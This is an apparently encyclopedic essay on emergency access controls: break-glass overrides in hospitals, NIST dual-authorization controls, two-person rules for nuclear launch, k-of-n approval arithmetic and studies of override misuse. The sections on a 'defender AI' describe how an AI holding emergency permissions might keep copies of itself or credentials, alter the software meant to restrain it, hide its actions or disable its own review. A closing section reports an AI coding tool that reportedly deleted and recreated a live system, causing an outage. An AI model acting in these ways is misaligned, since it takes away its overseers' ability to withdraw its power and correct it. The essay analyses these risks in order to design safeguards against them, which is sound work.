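# Break-glass access, dual authorization and other ways to grant emergency permissions

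## What an emergency grant is and what it must balance

An emergency grant temporarily gives a person or program extra permissions because of an emergency. Hospitals, software companies, armies and governments all have some form of this, because their ordinary rules restrict access tightly and following those rules would occasionally do more harm than breaking them.

Australians can put an access code on their My Health Record, a national online summary of a patient's conditions, allergies and medicines. Suppose an ambulance brings a driver to hospital after a crash, unconscious and in critical condition. Staff identify the driver from a licence and a Medicare card, but the hospital has no earlier notes, and the driver has locked the national record with a code and cannot give it to the doctor.

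*My Health Record emergency access function*, guidance from Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), uses a crash like this one as its model case of proper use. The doctor may override the lock without anyone else's agreement by clicking a button and confirming that the legal conditions hold. The hospital keeps its access for five days, after which the patient's own settings return. The Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, is notified automatically and may ask the hospital to explain why it used the override. Australia has since rewritten the rules under which clinics use the system, but patients keep the same power to restrict their records, according to *My Health Records Rules* (2026), a summary of the changes by the regional health organisation Healthy North Coast.

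### Permission, capability and privilege

A *permission* is what a system's rules allow a person or program to do, and whoever sets the rules can withdraw it. A *capability* is what that person or program can actually do, whatever the rules say. People often have one without the other. For example, a database administrator may be able to copy the patient's file straight off the disk without having permission to read it, while a doctor with full permission can't read it when the network is down. (A "capability token" in computer security is different. It is a digital object that carries a permission.) An emergency grant changes permissions. It may also change capabilities, and the person who made the grant cannot always reverse that change.

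*Least privilege* is the principle that each user or program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on engineering practice at Google, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues apply it to people, automated tasks and individual machines. They argue for it even when staff are trusted, because an honest engineer may make an outage worse with a typing error, and a thief may be using an honest engineer's password.

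The opposite habit is to grant *standing privileges*, permissions that people hold all the time. In Barrett and colleagues' sample scheme, nobody has permanent access to read the most sensitive class of data. A rule that strict is workable only if people can get more access when they need it. Otherwise managers will hand out standing privileges just in case, and people will stop following the principle in practice.

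One of the two basic ways to grant extra permissions in an emergency is *break-glass access*, an override that a user can trigger alone. The system logs its use, and someone reviews it afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass. Georgie Haysom (2021) uses it for the override in Australia's My Health Record in *Are you using the My Health Record ‘break glass’ function appropriately?* According to the American Medical Association (AMA), break-glass functions in American hospitals require extra authentication and a specific reason before a restricted chart opens, and designated staff monitor each access. At Google, the term refers to a more drastic mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely, partly so that engineers can repair that system when a bad update has locked everyone out.

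*Dual authorization*, or the two-person rule, requires two authorized parties to consent to an action. The *approver* is the person, court or program whose consent a grant requires. Break-glass access has no approver at the moment of use. This makes it fast, but reviewers must decide afterward whether the access was justified.

### The NIST definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for government and other organisations. Three of its entries cover most aspects of emergency permissions, and each has blanks for the organisation to fill in.

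| Control | What it requires | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two authorized individuals approve before the action runs | Which commands or other actions need it |
| AC-3(10), audited override | Certain roles can override automated access controls, and the system keeps an audit record | Under which conditions, and for which roles |
| AC-2(2), automated management of temporary and emergency accounts | The system removes or disables such accounts by itself | After how long for each type of account, and whether to remove or disable |

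The blanks matter more than the wording. An organisation could satisfy AC-2(2) to the letter with an expiry date ten years off.

In its discussion of the control, NIST says that dual authorization reduces the risk from insiders. It advises organisations to consider rotating the duty so that the same two people do not start to collude, and to consider the risk of requiring dual authorization where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Under an older wording, still shown in *AC 3(2)*, a reference page from the security company Tenable, organisations do not require dual authorization in those situations. The newer wording leaves the decision to them.

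NIST names two kinds of situation for the audited override: a threat to human life, and an event that threatens an organisation's ability to do critical work. The hospital case is the first kind.

NIST distinguishes three kinds of account that administrators can easily confuse. An organisation creates a *temporary* account through the normal procedure to meet a short-term need. It creates an *emergency* account quickly in a crisis, and may skip the normal authorization to do so. Both should end automatically after a period set in advance. *Accounts of last resort*, such as a local login for use when the network is down, stay available and have no removal date. A system can therefore follow the guidance on emergency accounts and still contain a powerful login that never expires. NIST also lists emergency accounts among the types that an organisation may wish to prohibit because of the added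 risk.

### Six stages of a grant

Any emergency grant passes through request, approval, scope, use, expiry and review, though some systems merge two of these stages or leave one almost empty.

The *request* is a claim that an emergency exists and that ordinary permissions will not do. Under Australian law, the provider must reasonably believe that access is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and that getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. The consent condition does not apply if the threat is to public health or safety. Working in an emergency department does not meet the test by itself, and neither does treating a patient who has merely forgotten the code. The software cannot check whether the test is met, so it also opens the record when the doctor's claim is mistaken or dishonest.

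The Australian system requires almost no *approval*. OAIC recommends consulting a colleague where possible, but the override works without one. Where a second person must consent, that person may be unreachable or may consent without reviewing the request, which is known as *rubber-stamping*. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who feels unable to refuse a manager or someone standing over the desk. They write that a system in which people cannot comfortably say no is of little value.

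The *scope* is what the grant covers. The override gives the organisation, not only the doctor who clicked, access to documents that the patient has restricted. It does not open deleted information, hidden documents or the patient's personal notes. A wider scope is more likely to include what the responder needs, but it also exposes more information that is irrelevant to the emergency.

While using an emergency grant, people under pressure make mistakes, and those with wide access can also stray into matters unrelated to the emergency. How much anyone can find out later depends on how detailed the system's records are. A record of which file a user changed, and how, is good evidence, but a record that a user opened an all-purpose command session reveals almost nothing about what happened in it.

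*Expiry* ends the grant after a set time, five days in the Australian case, and a hospital that still needs the record must ask again. The grant can expire before the emergency ends, or repeated renewals can turn a temporary permission into a standing one.

Finally, at *review*, someone compares what happened with what the emergency required. Here the reviewer may be the agency that receives the notice, the hospital checking its own logs, or the patient, who can see the access history and choose to get a text message when someone uses the override. Review fails if nobody reads the logs, or if the reader doesn't know enough to tell an unusual action from a normal one. It also comes too late to stop the action under review, so it works by deterring people who expect consequences.

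### The always/never dilemma

Most of these failures come in pairs, one from making a grant that should not have been made and one from failing to make a grant that should have been. The best-known statement of this conflict is about nuclear weapons, where Peter Feaver calls it the *always/never dilemma* in his testimony to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). A nuclear force must always be able to act on a proper order, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thinks it could disable the weapons has a reason to strike first. But nobody must ever set off a weapon by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one of these requirements tend to make the other harder to meet.

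Engineers call a device fail-safe if a fault leaves it harmless. Feaver contrasts that with a system that would *fail impotent*, leaving the country unable to use its weapons when it needs them. He warns that design features that raise this risk could undermine deterrence. A coded lock on a warhead stops a thief, but it also stops a legitimate crew that never received the code. Delegating authority in advance helps keep weapons usable but makes misuse easier. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers examine the orders that let some US commanders use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. For this delegation to work, a commander had to hold everything needed to give a valid launch order, so he could also make an improper launch look proper to everyone below him.

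Requiring a second approver blocks more false requests but also makes more genuine ones fail, unless each approver is certain to grant genuine requests in time. Suppose an approver grants a genuine request in time with probability *a* and a false one with probability *f*. If two approvers must both consent, and they decide independently, the probabilities become *a*² and *f*². With invented values of 95% for *a* and 10% for *f*, the second approver cuts wrongful grants from 10% of false requests to 1%, but raises failures in real emergencies from 5% to nearly 10%. If either approver's consent is enough, only 0.25% of genuine requests fail, but 19% of false ones are granted.

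Whether to require a second signature depends on the stakes. Let *G* be the total loss if every genuine request failed, and *H* the total harm if every false one succeeded. The second signature prevents *f*(1 − *f*)*H* of harm and adds *a*(1 − *a*)*G* of loss. On the invented numbers, it is worthwhile once *H* is more than about half of *G*. In an emergency department, *G* includes lives and *H* is mostly lost privacy, so letting the doctor act alone looks sensible. With nuclear weapons, *H* is so large that designers accept a good deal of delay to reduce it. But the calculation overstates the benefit of a second signature, because approvers are seldom independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that an attacker who can compromise one workstation in a uniform fleet can probably compromise several, in which case two approvals give little more protection than one.

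The other safeguards can also delay or limit help. A confirmation message takes seconds, and narrow scopes and short time limits can cut off help that someone still needs. Even review, which blocks nothing, can make a doctor hesitate when a decision has to be quick, because misuse of the Australian override can bring civil or criminal penalties.

Safeguards can also be so tight that they make a system both less available and less safe. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to set up work-arounds, which the seniors may not know about. The result is a formal system that is slow in an emergency and an informal one without safeguards. The trade-off between availability and safety can be improved. Better communications, for example, can give a president more time to decide without making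 the weapons less available, and Feaver says earlier generations found similar improvements. But within any one design, someone still has to choose how much of each failure to accept.

### The defender AI problem

The same choice arises for a *defender AI*, an AI system that an organisation uses to detect and stop attacks, including attacks by other AI systems. Under least privilege, its permissions would normally be narrow. It might be allowed to read logs and quarantine a suspicious file, but not to shut down a data centre, cancel other people's credentials or enter machines its owner does not control. Attackers don't follow such restrictions or wait for approval, and they can choose to attack when the person who approves emergency permissions is asleep.

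A restricted defender may therefore lose. Feaver and Geers, writing about human commanders, observed that a cyber attack has often done its damage before anyone can gather evidence and prepare a response, and concluded that some automation of defence was inevitable. Yet a defender freed from its restrictions may become the danger. It may act on a false alarm. An attacker may fake an emergency to trigger the grant, or take over the defender once it holds the extra permissions. The system's own aims may also differ from what its operators believed, in which case the extra permissions give it a chance to act on those aims.

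How often a defender would need extra power is debatable. Feaver and Geers note that purely defensive measures can stop most cyber attacks, and that administrators already have the authority to protect their own networks. Many cases therefore require no extra power, but hard ones remain, such as a network of hijacked computers that belong to other people, or an attack that moves too fast for the permitted responses to contain.

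Ending a grant is also harder with an AI system than in the hospital. After five days the record closes, and the doctor keeps only what she remembers or wrote down. A program with wide permissions might keep passwords, copies of itself on other machines, or changes to the software that is supposed to restrain it. Withdrawing the permissions does not remove such a *lasting gain*, meaning anything a system obtains during a grant and keeps after the grant ends.

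The question is whether measures such as overrides, second approvers, coded locks and expiry dates could give a defender AI extra power for a time without a permanent loss of human oversight. The people in charge would need to withdraw its permissions on schedule and also have good reason to believe that it had gained no ability to resist or evade them the next time they said no.

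## Overrides that a user triggers alone and answers for later

Break-glass access has no approver, so protection must come from what users see just before they override a rule and what happens to them afterwards. In Portugal, for example, a 2005 law reserves genetic information for specialists in genetics. At São João hospital in Porto, the ethics commission and board decided who belongs to that group, and everyone else must use an override. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) studies five years of logs of the override's use.

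When a doctor outside the group clicks on a genetic report, the system denies access and shows a pop-up window explaining the override, the law behind it and the possible consequences of using it. To continue, the doctor must select a reason ("I belong or should belong to the group" or "I need this urgently") or type in another. The report then opens. At that moment, a break-glass system can send an email or text message to a responsible person, and someone later checks whether the access was justified.

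The refusal and the warning deter people who have little need for the report. The stated reason gives a reviewer a claim to check. But only the alert and the audit can lead to consequences, and hospitals find these steps the hardest to keep up.

Other hospitals vary the procedure. According to *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to electronic patient records, users in Norway may have to retype a password. Users there may also see only part of the record and have to repeat the override for each further part. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA requires a procedure for reaching records in an emergency, and Ferreira and colleagues cite the law as one of the legal grounds for break-glass. An override button is only one way to meet that requirement. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a 2026 proposal for a medical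 card that patients carry, still relies on the same mandatory justification, automatic logging and later review.

### What the warning did in Porto

Before the override existed, staff outside the group could freely open genetic reports, and did so 842 times in 18 months. With the override in place, they tried 5,608 times from May 2009 to the end of 2012. They used the override 3,071 times and gave up after the warning 2,537 times (45% of attempts).

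This does not mean that 45% of improper accesses were prevented, because some of those who gave up may have had good reasons to look, and some probably came back. The three people who used the override most also gave up often, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that these users closed the window a few times before accepting that there was no other way in. Successful accesses by outsiders rose from about 47 a month to about 70, although the hospital also had nearly three times as many genetic reports by then.

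Users gave urgency as the reason for 40% of overrides and membership of the authorised group for 27%. Among those who typed their own reason, about half wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. One frequent user claimed membership of the group all 131 times over four years. Either these claims were true and the hospital had defined the group too narrowly, since a doctor who orders a test needs the result, or they were false and nobody had acted on them.

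### Emergency accounts for computer systems

Companies that run large computer systems also need a way in when the login system itself fails. They usually keep an account or key that doesn't depend on that system. Administrators seal away its credentials and set an alarm that goes off whenever they are used. After each use, they replace the credentials (known as rotation), because anyone who handled them could otherwise get in again without an emergency.

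*How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes such an arrangement. Google's staff normally need a second person's approval to open a command session on a live server, even in an emergency, except during a lockout. Google creates the keys for lockouts in a separate, auditable process and stores them offline in tamper-resistant hardware. It also keeps a complete transcript of each session, but concedes that detecting malicious commands from logs is reactive and that people can disguise what they are doing.

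Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, object to emergency accounts that always hold powerful permissions, because anyone who steals the credentials gets all of those permissions at once. Their white paper promotes an alternative from the company AlienGiraffe AI, in which accounts have no permissions until several people approve access, and the permissions are removed automatically soon after. The worry is reasonable, but their main example, a breach at Microsoft, is weak support for it. The attackers got in through an old test account that had accumulated privileges, which is an argument against neglected accounts more than against sealed emergency accounts. The proposed design also needs a working approval system, which may not be available during a lockout.

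### How the exception becomes routine

Norwegian studies suggest that when the ordinary rules don't fit the work, staff override them routinely. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. So many staff used overrides, and so often, that they could no longer be called exceptions. The log was so large, and the reasons recorded in it so uninformative, that they judged it infeasible to audit for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of methods for spotting risky behaviour, cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves to open patient records, accessing roughly half of 100,000 records this way.

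Many Norwegian hospitals have two overrides, one for emergencies and a general one for legitimate needs that the rules don't cover. Hystad cites a later count by Røstad, in which staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used the general override 54,096 times in one month and the emergency one 67 times. Emergencies were also rare in Hystad's own figures from Sørlandet hospital, accounting for 180 of 33,577 overrides in August and September 2013. The largest category was internal control and quality assurance, with 10,031. Others included requests from a patient's clinician, follow-up work, and documents for insurers and public bodies. Senior doctors averaged fewer than eight overrides each over the two months, while one group of administrative staff averaged 43.

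These overrides are mostly for paperwork. The record system opened a file automatically when it could connect the employee to the patient's current care, for instance because the patient was in the employee's ward. But test results arrive after patients have gone home, and family doctors call about people discharged weeks ago. The rules didn't cover such cases, so employees had to use the override day after day. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access should follow the process of care, which changes constantly and often unpredictably.

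Frequent use then weakens the safeguards. Staff soon stop heeding a warning that appears before ordinary work. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, according to research that Hystad cites, a third of the heaviest users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. At Sørlandet, users told Hystad that the list often lacked the true reason, so even an honest employee could leave a false entry. Because staff there found overrides cumbersome, the hospital gave them wider standing access than it had first intended, even though the override rule was meant to enforce least privilege.

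An organisation can use the same logs to find and fix the gaps. Røstad and Edsberg treated the informative reasons as a list of needs that the ordinary rules should cover. Google similarly audits temporary access so that engineers can build the missing tool and nobody has to make the same request again.

### Optimistic security

The theory behind break-glass is older than most of these systems. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, imagines an employee who comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. The employee could fix the file but lacks permission to edit it, and the administrator cannot be found. Povey calls ordinary security pessimistic because it forbids whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. An optimistic system assumes that most requests are legitimate, grants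 them, and lets an administrator repair any damage from those that are not.

Povey does not propose this for everything. He sorts actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the system always blocks; and questionable ones in between, which may be proper but need more than the user's normal permissions. Only the questionable ones get optimistic treatment, and under strict rules:

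- Someone must certify in advance that each permitted operation has a second operation that reverses it.
- The system must authenticate the user.
- It must write everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the operation to a log that accepts additions but no changes.

Povey built a prototype for the Solaris operating system that enforced such rules and could roll back changes to files.

Later models made the override part of the access rules. Besides allowing or denying a request, the system can deny it unless the user accepts responsibility and an audit. Brucker and Petritsch's *Extending access control models with break-glass* (2009) is the usual reference for building this option into standard access-control models, where earlier systems had added it separately. More recent work tries to narrow the override. In *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), the system requires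 verified evidence of an emergency and releases only the smallest set of relevant records. This should expose fewer records, but the override may now also fail in a real emergency because there is no evidence the software can verify.

Optimistic security therefore depends on three conditions: administrators can undo the actions, they can tell who took them, and the prospect of punishment keeps misuse rare. Povey thought it a poor fit for accounting systems because of fraud, but suggested that in health care it might be better to act first and clean up later. That seems right for a mistaken edit to a patient's file, but an administrator can't make a nurse forget a neighbour's diagnosis after looking it up. Since the first condition fails for privacy, hospital break-glass depends on the other two.

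### The deterrence sum

Suppose a user would gain *g* from misusing an override, faces a penalty *F* if caught, and is caught with probability *p*. A user who weighs these up will hold back when *pF* is greater than *g*. The probability *p* has two parts: the chance *r* that anyone reviews the override, and the chance *d* that the reviewer recognises misuse. So the condition is

*r* × *d* × *F* > *g*.

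In an invented example, misusing an override gains the user 5 units, the penalty is 100, and reviewers recognise misuse 80% of the time. If they review half of all overrides, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40, well above the gain. If they review 1%, it is 0.8, which is too low to deter misuse. The hospital would then have to raise the penalty above 625, compared with 12.5 if it reviewed half. Employers can't raise penalties that much, because dismissal and the loss of a licence are already near the top of the range, and a court may not uphold them for one improper glance.

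If reviews target suspicious accesses, though, the chance that someone reviews a snoop's override can be much higher than the average. Hospitals need such targeting because their logs are huge. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) studies how to prioritise audits, using 48.6 million accesses from 28 working days at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Its alerts pick out employees who open the record of someone with the same surname, address or department, or of a near neighbour. Even then, auditors typically check only some of the alerts, according to *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019). *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) built profiles of how different groups of staff at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam used break-glass, so that investigators could see who behaved unlike their peers. An Oslo pilot that Hystad describes scored about 7.3 million record lookups, gave 150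 an especially high score and passed 29 to managers.

If a targeted 1% contains half of the misuse, *r* for a misuser is 50% again. But people can learn the pattern, and a careful thief will copy the habits of honest colleagues. A surname rule will catch a husband who looks up his wife's record, but not an employee who sells strangers' records.

There is some direct evidence that detection deters misuse. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial of 444 employees whom a large American medical centre's monitoring system had flagged for opening records without permission. The same night, 219 of them received an email telling them so. Over the seven-month trial, 4 of these employees did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so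 the email worked by changing what people expected.

The effect is large, but these were not specifically break-glass users. In the unwarned group, 313 of the 326 repeat accesses involved the same patient as before, so the email mostly stopped people from returning to a record they had already opened. It may do less to prevent a first offence. Culbertson also worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring.

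Logging also deters some proper use of records. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 17.6% of 395 health workers admitted to having read a record at least once without a professional reason, and 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read, because the system would log it. In another survey, of 264 staff, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way. If reviewers often mistake proper use for misuse, more review and harsher penalties will deter careful doctors as well as snoops.

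Review also takes labour, and routine overrides do the most harm by adding to it. Sørlandet had about 16,800 overrides a month. At a guessed five minutes each, reviewing half of them would take 700 hours a month, or four to five people working full time. Reviewing 1% would take 14 hours, while reviewing all 90 or so real emergencies would take less than eight. A hospital that moved routine work into its ordinary permissions would therefore have time to check all the remaining overrides. However, the accesses it moved would no longer require a reason or raise an override alert, and some of them would be snooping.

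### When the user is an AI system

All these measurements concern people, so each of the three conditions needs to be reassessed if the user is an AI system, such as a defender AI that can trigger its own override during an attack.

Whether anyone can undo an action depends mainly on the action. An administrator can release a quarantined file or unblock a network address, but nobody can recall data that has gone to another company, and restarting a hospital's network does not recover the time lost while it was down. Povey's rule also suits AI systems, which should act alone only where someone has already tested the reversal. Reversal is harder than in Povey's printer example because a program can take thousands of actions before the first reviewer opens the alert. Later actions may depend on earlier ones, so reversing a single step may no longer be enough.

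Identification looks more promising. If a program can reach data only through a monitored interface, the interface can record every command in full, whereas a doctor can read a screen over a colleague's shoulder and leave no trace. Google already sends much of its engineers' work through what it calls safe proxies. These tools carry out a fixed set of commands on behalf of a user, who need not be human, and leave an audit trail.

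Even a complete log of commands doesn't explain why they were run. It may also show which account was used but not who was responsible, because several copies of a program may share the account or an attacker may have planted the instructions that a copy followed. A program with an administrator's permissions may be able to alter the log, so the log has to be kept on a machine that the override doesn't give access to.

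The third condition is the weakest for an AI system, which has no salary or licence to lose. If nothing that follows a review matters to the system, *F* is zero, and so is the expected penalty, even if reviewers read every line. Operators can withdraw permissions, retrain the system or replace it, and these might count as losses to a system that pursues its tasks persistently. It would then have a motive to behave well when it expected review, but also, like a person, a motive to hide what it had done. Retraining can improve later behaviour even if the system doesn't anticipate it, but that correction comes after the first harm. Fining the company that runs the system is more reliable, since the company has something to lose and can respond by narrowing the override and reading the logs.

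The calculation also holds only if reviewers can still punish misuse afterwards. A nurse who reads a neighbour's record gains no power over the disciplinary committee, but a program with emergency control of accounts and logs might gain power over its reviewers. If it could disable the review with probability *s*, the expected penalty would shrink to (1 − *s*)*pF*, while the gain would grow to include freedom from later reviews. For such a system, logging is most useful while the override is still running, when an alarm can prompt someone to cut off access. An audit the following week adds little unless the override was too narrow to affect the audit.

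## Requiring a second person to consent

Dual authorization moves the check from after the action to before it, which matters most when nobody could undo the action.

### How a Minuteman crew launches a missile

The Minuteman is an American nuclear missile, and its crews work in pairs. After a launch order arrives, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The two officers open a safe that has two separate locks. Each officer can open only one of them.
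2. They take out a sealed envelope and compare the code inside it with the code in the order. Both must agree that the order is valid.
3. Each officer puts one of two launch keys into a slot on the control panel, and they turn the keys at the same time. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
4. A crew in another launch control centre also verifies the code and turns its keys. A launch therefore takes four opened locks and four turned keys.

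These steps limit what officers are able to do as well as what they are allowed to do, since an officer who ignored every rule still could not open the safe or turn both keys alone. The US Air Force also requires both people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the plane in 2015, many airlines began to require two people in the cockpit at all times. This was a weaker safeguard, because the second person could be a flight attendant, who might not recognise a dangerous setting in time. German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017.

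The missile officers check only that the order is authentic. Harold Hering, an Air Force major, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. The two-person rule protects against a rogue crew but not against a bad order, because no second person has to consent to the president's decision.

### How Google approves access to its servers

Google calls its version *multi-party authorization*. As the company described it in June 2024, an engineer who maintains a service is normally only an "eligible" member of the group that controls it, and eligible members have no permissions. To get them, the engineer requests temporary membership and gives a business reason. If the service is sensitive enough, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress. Another authorized employee then approves or refuses the request. Approval makes the engineer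 a full member, typically for less than a day.

Most work doesn't need a second person's consent. The safe proxies described in the previous section run harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, without approval. They require consent only for risky commands, such as deleting data or shutting down a service. This keeps the number of requests low enough for approvers to read them.

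Google also requires a colleague to review an engineer's code and configuration before its servers will run them. Without that rule, an engineer whose access request had been refused could run the same commands without logging in, by putting them into the next software update.

Google's approvers must judge whether the emergency is real and whether the requested access fits it, which is harder than the missile officers' task of checking whether two codes match. The rule also exists only in software, so anyone who gains control of the authorization system can get around it.

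### The arithmetic of k of n

The first section showed that a second approver blocks more false requests but also more genuine ones. Adding a spare approver can reduce both the number of false requests approved and the number of genuine ones blocked. Under a *k-of-n* rule, any *k* of *n* approvers can authorize an action. A threshold scheme can enforce the same rule cryptographically on a secret, such as a decryption key.

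Suppose each holder consents to a wrongful request with probability *p* = 0.01, is unavailable with probability *q* = 0.05, and errs or goes missing independently of the others. If both of two holders must consent, then:

- a wrongful request succeeds with probability *p*² = 0.0001;
- the rule blocks everyone, because at least one holder is away, with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² = 0.0975, or 9.75%.

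With two of three:

- a wrongful request succeeds with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, about 0.0003;
- the rule blocks everyone only if at least two holders are away, which has probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³, about 0.7%.

The third holder triples the risk of wrongful use, because three pairs could now wrongly agree, but cuts the risk of a lockout to less than a thirteenth of what it was. Requiring two of three holders to agree makes both risks lower than they are when one person can act alone (0.01 for wrongful use and 5% for a lockout).

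In general, the chance of wrongful use is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. The chance of a lockout is the same sum with *q* in place of *p*, for *i* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*.

These figures assume that holders make errors independently. Suppose instead that 10% of each holder's errors come from a cause that affects every holder at once, such as a forged message that would fool anybody. A shared error then occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and two separate errors coincide with probability (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. Under two of two, the probability of wrongful use rises to about 0.0011, about eleven times the earlier figure.

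| Rule | Wrongful use, independent errors | Wrongful use, 10% of errors shared | Lockout, independent absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.1% |

If holders' errors are independent, requiring three of five holders instead of two of two makes wrongful use about ten times rarer. If their errors are shared, the change makes almost no difference, because adding holders cannot bring the rate of wrongful use below 0.001. Once the rate is near that limit, an organisation gains more by choosing holders who differ from one another than by adding more. The thieves who robbed the Ronin cryptocurrency network in 2022 needed five of its nine keys, and one company held four of them.

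People who work separately don't necessarily make independent errors. In one experiment, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but over a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

### When extra checkers make things worse

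The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known argument against simply adding people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could reduce security. He described three ways redundancy can backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy* reprints long passages of his argument.

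One risk of redundancy is the *common-mode error*, a single fault that disables every component. In Sagan's example, an extra jet engine can keep a plane flying when the others fail, but it can also explode and destroy them. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777 instead of three or more. Similarly, an extra guard may help the attackers.

Another is *social shirking*. Unlike spare engines, people know when they are backups, and they may relax because they expect someone else to catch the problem. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down.

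Shirking can cancel the whole benefit of a second signature. In the example above, one careful approver consents to 1% of wrongful requests. If two approvers each rely on the other and their error rates rise to 10%, they jointly consent to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of wrongful requests. The organisation gets the same protection as with one approver, but needs two people to be available.

Sagan's last problem is *overcompensation*, in which people take bigger risks because they trust the backup. He uses it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers who had supported postponing the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them that the rocket joint had a second rubber seal, but the cold weakened both seals. Engineers may similarly submit untested changes because they assume the approver will test them. Bad requests would have to become a hundred times more common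 to cancel out the second check if the approvers are independent, but only nine times more common if 10% of errors are shared.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) objected that Sagan had assumed how much these effects matter, which is an empirical question. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. Six guards would then stop about 91% of attacks, compared with a maximum of 84% for any number of guards in Sagan's model. No public data showed which assumption was right, and Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

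Bunn also pointed out that a very small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. A larger force is more likely to include a traitor, but can make sure that the traitor never works alone. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

### Bribery experiments

Sagan and Bunn were concerned mainly with guards who fail or defect one at a time, but two holders can also agree to break the rules together. In business and government, the requirement that two people take part in a decision is called the *four-eyes principle*. Schikora (2011) notes in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* that it had become a standard recommendation against corruption with little evidence to support it.

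Schikora tested the two-person rule in a laboratory bribery game and found that having two people decide together increased corrupt behaviour. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. This made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, cites another experiment in which the rule increased corruption, and considers communication between the two partners as a possible explanation for the mixed results.

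The bribes in these laboratory experiments are small and participants don't risk prison, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an employer's approvers will collude. But they are evidence against assuming that two people are automatically more honest than one. A person who would hesitate to take a bribe alone may find it easier once a partner has suggested it. Pairing people who have no common interest in the outcome should help, as should rotating the duty, which NIST advises.

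### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The cause is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro change a live system. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which retells the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the 13-hour interruption mainly affected China. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that this was one of at least two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

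Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, specifically an engineer's misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, that no customer had contacted the company about it, and that the claim of a second AWS outage was "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorization before any action, but that this engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

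The two accounts are compatible in that a tool was working with a person's permissions, those permissions were too broad, and no second person had to approve the tool's changes to the live system. Kiro asks for authorization by default, but this is a weak form of dual authorization because the person it asks wants the job finished and can change the setting.

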